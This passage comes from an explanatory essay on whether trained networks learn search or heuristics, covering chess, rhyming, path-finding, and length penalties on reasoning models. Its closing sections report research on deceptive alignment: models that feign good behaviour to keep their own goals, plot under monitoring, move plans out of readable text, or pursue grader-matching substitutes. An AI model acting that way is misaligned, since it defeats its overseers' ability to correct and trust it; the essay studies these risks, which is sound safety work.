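| Leela | 2,292 (88.6%) | 2,418 (95.9%) | 2,858 (99.6%) |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | Not tested | 2,299 (95.4%) | Not tested |

Scoring the moves one by one, rather than choosing a move in a single pass, adds 126 rating points for Leela and 215 for AlphaZero, and a tree search adds several hundred more. Scoring moves individually would add little if these networks already compared all the moves well within a single pass. Some of the gain comes from extra computation, since scoring 30 moves takes about 30 passes. Still, any search these networks do internally is a poor substitute for search outside them.

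Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers in a smaller model while keeping the total number of parameters the same. It solved 54.7% of puzzles with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Depth helps, at least up to about eight layers. A model that looked ahead one step per layer would need depth, but so would a model whose heuristics build on earlier heuristics.

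A simplicity prior that ignored running time would presumably favour a program much like Stockfish, which produced the training data and is probably among the shortest programs that reproduce it exactly. The transformer can't run that program in 16 layers. It remains about 400 rating points weaker than the version of Stockfish used to train it, as we would expect from any method that approximates a long search with a fixed amount of computation. The limit on computation explains this outcome, so we can't infer from it whether training also prefers short programs or fast ones among those that fit.

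### One line, or several?

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network without its tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each square of the board as a token. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker one does not. Each puzzle has a single best line, which begins with the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move.

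To find where the network stores important information, the researchers made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example with one piece removed. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important, even though the network only has to output the first move. Replacing its activations in the tenth layer typically did as much damage as lowering the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the 61 squares that played no special part in the puzzle, the equivalent drop was from 50% to about 37%.

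The network also has a connection that carries information from this square back to the square where the first move lands. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this connection, one of about 1.5 million of its type, would lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe predicted the landing square of the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

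The network therefore represents a later move and uses it to choose the first one. This is look-ahead, but not necessarily search. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares different lines. A network might recognise a familiar combination, such as a knight sacrifice followed by checkmate with a rook, and retrieve both moves together. The researchers also chose puzzles that shallow rules fail to solve, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

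Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for competing lines. He used 609 positions in which two lines were roughly equally good and the network gave each a probability of about one half. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to begin the other line. We would expect this if the network weighed the consequences of both lines. He also found traces of the player's third move and weak traces of the fourth.

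Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching, since two recognised combinations that compete for the same output would probably react similarly. One part of the network mattered most in lines that end in checkmate and another in lines that do not, and their importance also depended on whether successive moves landed on the same square. The mechanism looks more like a collection of specialised routines than one planner that handles every line the same way, although some parts treated earlier and later moves alike.

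Leela also illustrates the duplication needed in a network without loops. Jenner and colleagues found 78 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens, that follow the possible moves of a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They are spread fairly evenly over the layers. A short chess program would define the knight's move once and reuse it. This network seems to hold many versions, probably because it needs the rule at several depths. This duplication is more consistent with a prior that counts gates than with one that counts program bits, but the architecture would require copies whatever training favored. Under a speed prior with a heavy penalty per step, we would expect less look-ahead than researchers found, but leaving later layers idle would give the network no advantage.

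### Solved, then overruled

Finding a search-like mechanism in a network doesn't show that the mechanism determines the network's output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela's policy network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move was the first choice in a middle layer, but the network's final choice was a different move. They collected 8,648 such positions.

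Look-ahead appeared to work normally in these positions. The player's second move was again important to the network's computation, and a probe identified it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. The preference for safe play did change, growing in the last layers. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

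The late layers greatly improve play overall. Stopping after the layer labelled 11 gives a player rated about 1,100, while the full network reaches almost 2,300. But the late layers also favour cautious moves in some positions where caution is wrong. Leela's policy network learns to imitate the results of a tree search, and on these puzzles that search would have put 93% of its effort into the correct move, so the training method did not cause the errors.

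In 97% of these positions, the network's own value output rated the position after the correct move as better than the position after the move it chose. Running the network once more on each of those two resulting positions and comparing the values would therefore have corrected nearly all the mistakes. Either the single pass never makes that comparison, or other factors outweigh it.

Neither prior in its simple form would lead us to expect this mixture. A simplicity prior favours a short general planner, which would not need separate rules that overrule its correct answers. A speed prior favours a fast set of rules, which would not include a look-ahead mechanism whose results go unused. Training had to produce one set of weights for all positions, and in the result look-ahead seems to have some influence, but less than learned caution. This is close to Hubinger's reply to Shah, in which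 heuristics do well and some search improves on them.

### Paths and sums

The algorithm is easier to recognise in graph problems, where a network has to find a path between two linked points. In 2024, Brinkmann and colleagues identified an interpretable path-finding algorithm in a small transformer trained on trees. The transformers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* followed many paths at once by merging sets of reachable points, and they handled different starts and goals, so they pass some of the tests for search. They don't need to score the paths, though, because any first step that leads to the goal will do.

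A simplicity prior would favour a rule that works at any distance, while a cap on the number of layers would limit how far the search could reach. These transformers could search only slightly further than they had in training, so their method was general only within a narrow range. Larger graphs were also harder to learn. Neither prior predicts this, because a search method can be short and still fit easily into the available layers.

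For arithmetic, by contrast, Sandmann and colleagues report that Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that neural networks can use a collection of heuristics instead of one general algorithm. In a hypothetical example, one rule for 86 + 68 might support every answer that ends in 4, and another might support every answer between 150 and 160. Only 154 fits both. Such rules are unreliable alone, but together they often pick out the correct answer.

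This is evidence against a literal preference for short programs, because the method children learn for addition is short and works for numbers of any length. It isn't clear evidence for a speed prior, since adding two short numbers takes only a few steps. One possible reason is that gradient descent can learn heuristics one at a time. The transformer that learned modular addition did find a general method, but it trained only on that task, whereas a language model has to learn arithmetic along with everything else in its training text.

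### Does a language model choose its rhyme in advance?

Language models write one token at a time, so rhyming is a convenient test of whether they plan ahead. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. After a first line that ends in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". They found an internal feature for "rabbit" that controlled both the last word and the words leading up to it.

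Hanna and Ameisen defined planning by two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also changes the words leading up to that word so that they fit it. They tested for both in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

The simplest test requires a model to anticipate only one word. It has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The largest model had features for "accountant" before it wrote the article, and suppressing them made it choose "an" less often. In a similar test with numbers, smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are" before the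 number.

Couplets require planning over a longer distance, and the models did much worse on them. The largest produced a correct rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen altered its features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, it switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. The earlier words of the second line changed too, but the changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely. A steered model completed the second line it had written without steering with the new rhyme about as often as the one it had written under steering. The larger models had features for a particular word, such as "night", early enough to set up a phrase like "in the night" in only a small minority of couplets.

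In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They used probes to look for the coming rhyme at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In each family, the largest model clearly encoded more about the rhyme at the line break than at the first word of the second line.

They then tested whether the models used this information by inserting activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. The table shows how often the second line matched the other couplet's rhyme when they replaced the activations in every layer.

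| Model | Changed at the last word | Changed at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 27 billion parameters | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion parameters | 75% | 2% |

None of the other 11 models exceeded 7% at the line break. They attend to the rhyming word as they generate text and make no measurable use of the information the probes found at the line break. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the information moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30, and Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. They used only five pairs of prompts for these experiments, but a separate method with ten rhyme sounds gave the same pattern.

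Even the Gemma result shows only that the model stores a rhyme and uses it later. Many words fit a rhyme such as "-ight", and neither study tested whether the models compare several possible endings before choosing one. The evidence for explicit search is therefore much weaker for rhyming than for Sokoban.

Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model. Both priors would favor what most of the models do, which is to look back at the rhyming word when they need it, because making an early copy takes extra machinery and saves little. The copy in the Gemma model would be worthwhile if it helped the model choose better words along the way, but nobody has shown that it does.

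The planning mechanisms also differ from task to task. Hanna and Ameisen found that a model could plan ahead to "accountant" when choosing the article "an", but did not plan ahead when writing couplets. They describe these as piecemeal abilities without a unified mechanism. A strong preference for short programs would favour one routine shared by all such tasks. Training seems instead to have added each ability where it was common enough in the text, and reduced the loss enough, to be worth learning.

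Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training on text does little to encourage planning. The model always continues from the correct text, so a badly chosen word never affects the words after it. Reinforcement learning may encourage planning more, because the model continues from its own words and its earlier choices affect the rest of what it writes.

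## What happens when training penalises long reasoning?

A language model that writes out its reasoning can take more steps than fit into one forward pass. For each new token, it runs the same weights again and rereads its own text, which serves as memory. A 16-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 16,000 layers in sequence. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected such memory to favour learned search, because a system that can save intermediate results has much more time to finish its computation.

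Tokens are easy to count, so training can penalise a model for each one it generates. It's much harder to penalise steps inside a forward pass. Penalties on long reasoning are therefore the closest practical test of whether penalising running time makes models replace search with heuristics.

### Search in writing

In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example with the target 10 and the numbers 2, 3 and 5, all of which the player must use. The search starts with 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 10 and 3. Their sum is 13 and their difference is 7, so the search goes back to the start and tries 2 × 3 = 6. That leaves 5 and 6, whose sum is 11 and difference is 1. The search goes back again, tries 2 + 3 = 5, and reaches the target with 5 + 5. Written out line by line, this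 is explicit search in text, because it proposes steps, checks the results and backtracks from dead ends.

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can learn to search like this. They ran simple search programs, using 12 strategies, on 500,000 Countdown problems and wrote out the attempts as text, including the mistakes. Only 57% reached the target. They trained one 250-million-parameter model on these transcripts and another on short, correct solutions to all 500,000 problems. Although the model trained on searches had seen far fewer correct answers, it solved 51.27% of problems with new sets of numbers, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on solutions.

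The transcripts left out the scores that the search programs used to decide which branch to try. The model had to make those judgments within its forward passes, so even this written search depended on learned heuristics. It also had to do its own arithmetic and made about two errors per attempt.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the searching model further in two ways. One method trained it on its own correct attempts, and the other rewarded both correctness and short text. They raised accuracy by about 5 and 6 percentage points respectively, and with either method the model visited fewer states on its way to a correct answer. Only the second method penalised length, so a model can learn to search less without a penalty if it gets better at judging what to try next.

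Writing out a search also uses tokens that could be used for other things. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compared a backtracking model with one that writes only solutions, using the same test-time computing budget for both. On ordinary Countdown, the direct model did better at every budget. Its answers are short, so the same budget can cover more attempts. The gap narrowed, and sometimes reversed, on a version that deepens the search tree by stacking two Countdown problems. Written search therefore seems most useful when a solution needs many dependent steps. However, sampling many direct answers and keeping one that works is also a search, so the comparison is not purely between search and heuristics.

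Reinforcement learning can teach backtracking without any transcripts of searches. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this for a simple model of path-finding. A learner that sees only shortest paths may never learn what to do after a wrong turn, so its search can take exponentially long. If it is instead rewarded for reaching the goal, it makes wrong turns during training and learns to back out of them efficiently.

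### Putting a price on tokens

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a problem, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The simplest length penalty, as *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes it, gives an answer of L tokens the reward

1 − γL if it is correct, and 0 if it is not.

Suppose γ is 1/20,000. A correct answer then earns 0.8 if it takes 4,000 tokens and 0.5 if it takes 10,000. On some hard problem, a model might succeed 60% of the time by working straight through in 4,000 tokens, and 90% of the time by searching for 10,000 tokens. The average rewards are

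0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for the direct method, and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for search.

Training therefore favours the direct method, even though it fails four times as often. If γ is 1/40,000, the averages become 0.54 for the direct method and 0.675 for search, so training favours search. The two averages are equal when γ is about 1/22,000. This penalty grows in proportion to running time, rather than by one bit per doubling.

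*Think Dense, Not Long* reports that naively adding a length penalty often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. Other designs try to avoid this. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2025), when the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its reasoning model Kimi k1.5, it compared answers to the same question and penalised the longer ones. ThinkPrune instead cuts responses off at a maximum length, which it lowers in stages. A response that runs over usually contains no answer, so it gets no reward. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also describes a penalty that is more lenient on long responses, to leave room for difficult questions.

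*Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden et al., 2025) makes the length penalty depend on a problem's difficulty. The model tries each problem several times during training, and the penalty per token is proportional to the share of attempts that succeed. With 16 attempts, the penalty per token is 16 times larger for a problem the model always solves than for one it solves once.

*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) puts the desired length in the prompt. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.0003 for every token above or below the requested number. A correct answer that misses by 1,000 tokens scores 0.7, and one that misses by more than 3,333 scores less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. A second version treats the requested number only as a maximum. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) reports training a language model with both rewards,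 using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### Less searching or less talking?

These penalties can save many tokens with little loss of accuracy. Xiang and colleagues halved the length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to maths problems without a significant drop in performance. Aggarwal and Welleck started from the same model and trained one version to give answers of an exact length and another to stay under a maximum. The exact-length version scored about 1% below a model trained with the same 4,000-token limit but no length target, and the maximum-length version matched that model.

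L1's accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each halving of the token budget lowers accuracy by about the same amount. The exact-length target lowered accuracy slightly, mainly on AIME, the hardest of its maths tests, where models without a target sometimes write very long chains of reasoning.

If the models were only becoming less wordy, they would backtrack and check as often as before but describe it more briefly. Several groups counted the words that usually mark these steps, such as "recheck". The table compares these counts with the length of the text. The L1 row compares 512-token and 4,096-token answers from the same model. The other rows compare a model before and after training with a penalty. The penalty in *Leash* (2025) adapts during training.

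| Experiment | Length that remains | Checking or backtracking words that remain | Change in their share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 49% | 38% (from 34.9 to 13.3 per answer) | Down by about a fifth |
| *Leash* | 37% (from 16,900 to 6,200 tokens) | 39% (from 9.38 to 3.62 per answer) | Almost none |
| L1 | 12.5% | About 6% | Down by about half |

Backtracking and checking therefore fell at least roughly in proportion to length, and in two of the three cases they fell faster. Counting words is a crude measure, because a model can write "wait" out of habit or change course without using such a word. *AALC* (2025) instead uses another language model, GPT-4o, to identify backtracking, verification, setting subgoals and listing cases. All four became less frequent as the answers got shorter.

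Much of the lost checking may have been pointless, so its loss doesn't show that heuristics replaced useful search. Xiang and colleagues mention reasoning models that write more than 10,000 tokens in reply to "What is 2 + 3?", repeatedly going over the same first steps. They also cite earlier work that found models keep writing after reaching a correct solution. Removing that text removes many backtracking words without requiring the model to learn a new heuristic.

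The effect also varies with difficulty. Before the penalty, Xiang and colleagues' model used 2.41 times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones. Afterwards it used 5.35 times as many, and used only 21% of its tokens on the easier half of the problems. The reward was designed to widen this gap, so the result doesn't show what a uniform penalty would do, but it does show that a model can learn to answer directly where that works and still reason at length where it doesn't.

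L1 provides some evidence that heuristics improved as well. It averaged 46.2% on four maths tests with about 720 tokens per answer, while an ordinary model of the same size and family averaged 41.0% with slightly longer answers. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that training carries reasoning patterns over from long chains to short ones. If so, the model now directly applies some of what it used to work out by trial and correction. But L1 also had far more training on maths problems, which could account for part of the gain.

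The clearest count of search steps still comes from Countdown, where Gandhi and colleagues could list every state the model visited. There, training made the search shorter and more accurate but did not remove it.

### When the steps move inside

A penalty on tokens doesn't apply to the computation a model does inside a forward pass. Training with such a penalty therefore favours moving reasoning steps from the text into the layers, wherever the layers can perform them.

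Deng, Choi and Shieber showed in 2024 that a model can learn to solve problems without writing out its steps. They trained a model to write every step, then removed the steps a few tokens at a time, training it further after each removal, until it wrote only the answer. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with up to 99% accuracy. Standard training without written steps failed beyond four-digit numbers. The method worked less well on school word problems. A 7-billion-parameter model solved just over half of them without writing any steps, fewer than it solved when it wrote them out.

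Yu and colleagues tried a more direct method in the same year. They let a model reason at length, collected its final answers, and trained the model to give those answers immediately. This worked for some tasks, such as ignoring misleading remarks in a question or judging the quality of other answers, but not for maths problems that need step-by-step reasoning.

Multiplication is a fixed procedure that never requires backtracking, so the first result shows that a few layers can replace many written steps, but not that they can replace a written search. A written search that backtracks a hundred times needs a hundred attempts in sequence. To fit it into one forward pass, a network might explore many branches in parallel, as path-finding transformers do, in which case it would still be searching, but without writing the search down. Otherwise, it would have to judge the branches well enough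 to need only a few of them, and heuristics would then have replaced search.

A model that writes less text is therefore not necessarily searching less. In an ordinary transformer, writing less does reduce computation. A model with 1.5 billion parameters performs about 3 billion operations per token, so writing 5,000 fewer tokens saves about 15 trillion operations. But the remaining forward passes may do more useful work, in layers that previously contributed little. Shorter text may not save computation in latent reasoning, which *Learning When to Stop* covers. A latent reasoning model feeds its internal activations back into the network in place of words, much as looped models do, so it can take many steps without writing anything.

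Counts of backtracking words would miss both kinds of change. Researchers would have to look for competing candidates in the activations, as others have done for Sokoban, before and after training with a length penalty.

### Too little time to deceive

Some AI safety researchers have also proposed penalising computation to discourage deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal of its own but behaves well in training so that training will not change that goal. Such a model has to do extra thinking, so a time penalty might make it score worse than a model that isn't deceptive.

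*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an April 2022 post, sets out the argument with three imaginary programs. All three search for good actions, but they store different things.

| Program | What it stores | What it works out each time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | A good stand-in for the training goal | How to achieve that goal |
| Simple deceptive | A very simple goal of its own | That it must pass training, what training rewards, and how to achieve that |
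| Fast deceptive | Both goals and a test for whether training is over | The result of the test, then how to achieve the relevant goal |

The fast deceptive program is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so simplicity priors and speed priors both favour the honest one. The simple deceptive program may be shorter than the honest one because it doesn't have to store the training goal, but it has to work out that goal every time it runs. Whether a prior favours it over the honest program depends on how heavily the prior penalises a step of computation compared with a bit of storage.

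For example, suppose that an honest program needs 1,000 extra bits to store the training goal, while a deceptive program works it out in 100,000 steps, on top of a million steps that both programs need. If the penalty is one bit per doubling of time, the extra steps add only about 0.14 bits, so the deceptive program is strongly favoured. If the penalty is 0.02 bits per step, they add 2,000 bits, and the honest program is favoured. The post predicts that storing a useful fact will usually incur a smaller penalty than rediscovering it, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates on the way. The proposed training method is to give a network very little computation time and increase it slowly until the network can only just do the task.

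A commenter objected that real networks may have no general planning routine into which training can insert one goal or another. The commenter also described a system that is trained to guard diamonds and might learn to fool the cameras its trainers use to judge it. The author agreed that the argument doesn't cover this case, because the system has no second goal to conceal and does no extra planning about how to survive training.

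Evan Hubinger discussed the idea with the author at length but was more sceptical. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, he points out that a model with memory can work out the training goal once and store it. After that, deception takes only the time needed to look up the goal. As in his argument about minimal circuits, if the model searches for an algorithm, the one it finds needn't be fast.

Hubinger also expects speed priors to generalise badly. His example is a program that learns to predict balls bouncing in a box. If the balls collide only with their neighbours during training, the fastest program checks only neighbouring pairs, and it fails once the balls mix. More varied training would help. He still thinks a shift towards speed would probably make systems safer overall, but it might also make them less capable, so developers might not want to make that shift.

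### A penalty close to the one proposed

A second post from 2022, *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, comes close to describing today's length penalties. It proposes letting a network use its own output as a scratchpad over several runs, and penalising the average number of runs during training. It compares this to chain-of-thought reasoning.

The post recommends penalising average computation rather than capping the maximum. Suppose a cap allows 10,000 tokens, but an easy question needs only 500. A deceptive model could use the other 9,500 for scheming without any penalty, whereas a penalty on the average would lower its reward for using them. ThinkPrune has this weakness because any correct answer below the cap earns the full reward. Xiang and colleagues' method penalises long reasoning most on easy problems, where a cap leaves the most spare tokens, but very little on hard ones.

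The penalty may still be too small to matter. In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a rough estimate for a hypothetical network with 1,000 layers that can take at most 10,000 steps in sequence. If deciding to play along with training takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. Storing a more complex goal, such as honesty, might take at most a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. On these figures, the deceptive model loses more from the extra thinking than it gains from a simpler goal. But Carlsmith warns that both effects could be negligible compared with other factors, such as the developers' choice of scratchpad size.

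A deceptive model would have to do even more reasoning if it also had to check repeatedly whether it was safe to act on its own goal. Carlsmith compares this to planning a coup in a state where the police watch everyone and set traps. Heavy monitoring therefore makes a penalty on long reasoning more effective against deceptive models, because it gives them more to think about.

Suppose that deceptive planning in written reasoning adds 50 tokens to a 6,000-token answer. With γ at 1/20,000, each correct answer earns 0.0025 less reward, and a rise in accuracy of about 0.3 percentage points would offset the loss. Training might eventually respond to a difference that small, but many other influences on the reward are larger.

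A length penalty also applies only to planning that the model writes down, where people can read it. If a short deceptive plan moves into the forward pass, the penalty no longer applies to it and the developers no longer see it. Two of the measures Carlsmith lists are putting models under more time pressure and making them plan in text that humans can follow. A strong length penalty may add some time pressure but lead models to do less of their planning in readable text. The experiments with length penalties measured accuracy, length and reasoning style, so they provide no direct evidence on whether the penalties increase or reduce deception.

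### Goals that are quick to compute

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a time penalty may make a network less likely to learn search, but may also favour the wrong goal in a network that does search.

The intended goal can take a long time to apply, because a network that pursues it directly has to work out which actions serve it in each situation. Training can avoid this work by giving the network a substitute goal that is easier to evaluate and usually leads to the same result. Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an example. People care about food and avoiding pain, which are easy to recognise, rather than about spreading their genes. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later.

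A length penalty can make such a substitute more attractive even when it does the job less well. Suppose a model that pursues the intended goal succeeds on 95% of training tasks and takes 6,000 tokens, while one that pursues a quick substitute succeeds on 85% and takes 2,000. Without a penalty, training favours the intended goal. With γ at 1/20,000, the average rewards are

0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 for the intended goal, and 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 for the substitute.

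Verification was among the things that declined in the length experiments, which makes this warning more concrete. A model can often skip a check without harm on a maths problem with a known answer, but on a task where an answer can look right without doing what the user wanted, that check may be the step that would catch the failure. The maths experiments could not reveal whether a model's goal had changed from solving the problem to matching the grader, because the reward depended only on length and whether the final answer matched the stored one. A model with either goal would have earned the same reward for the same text.
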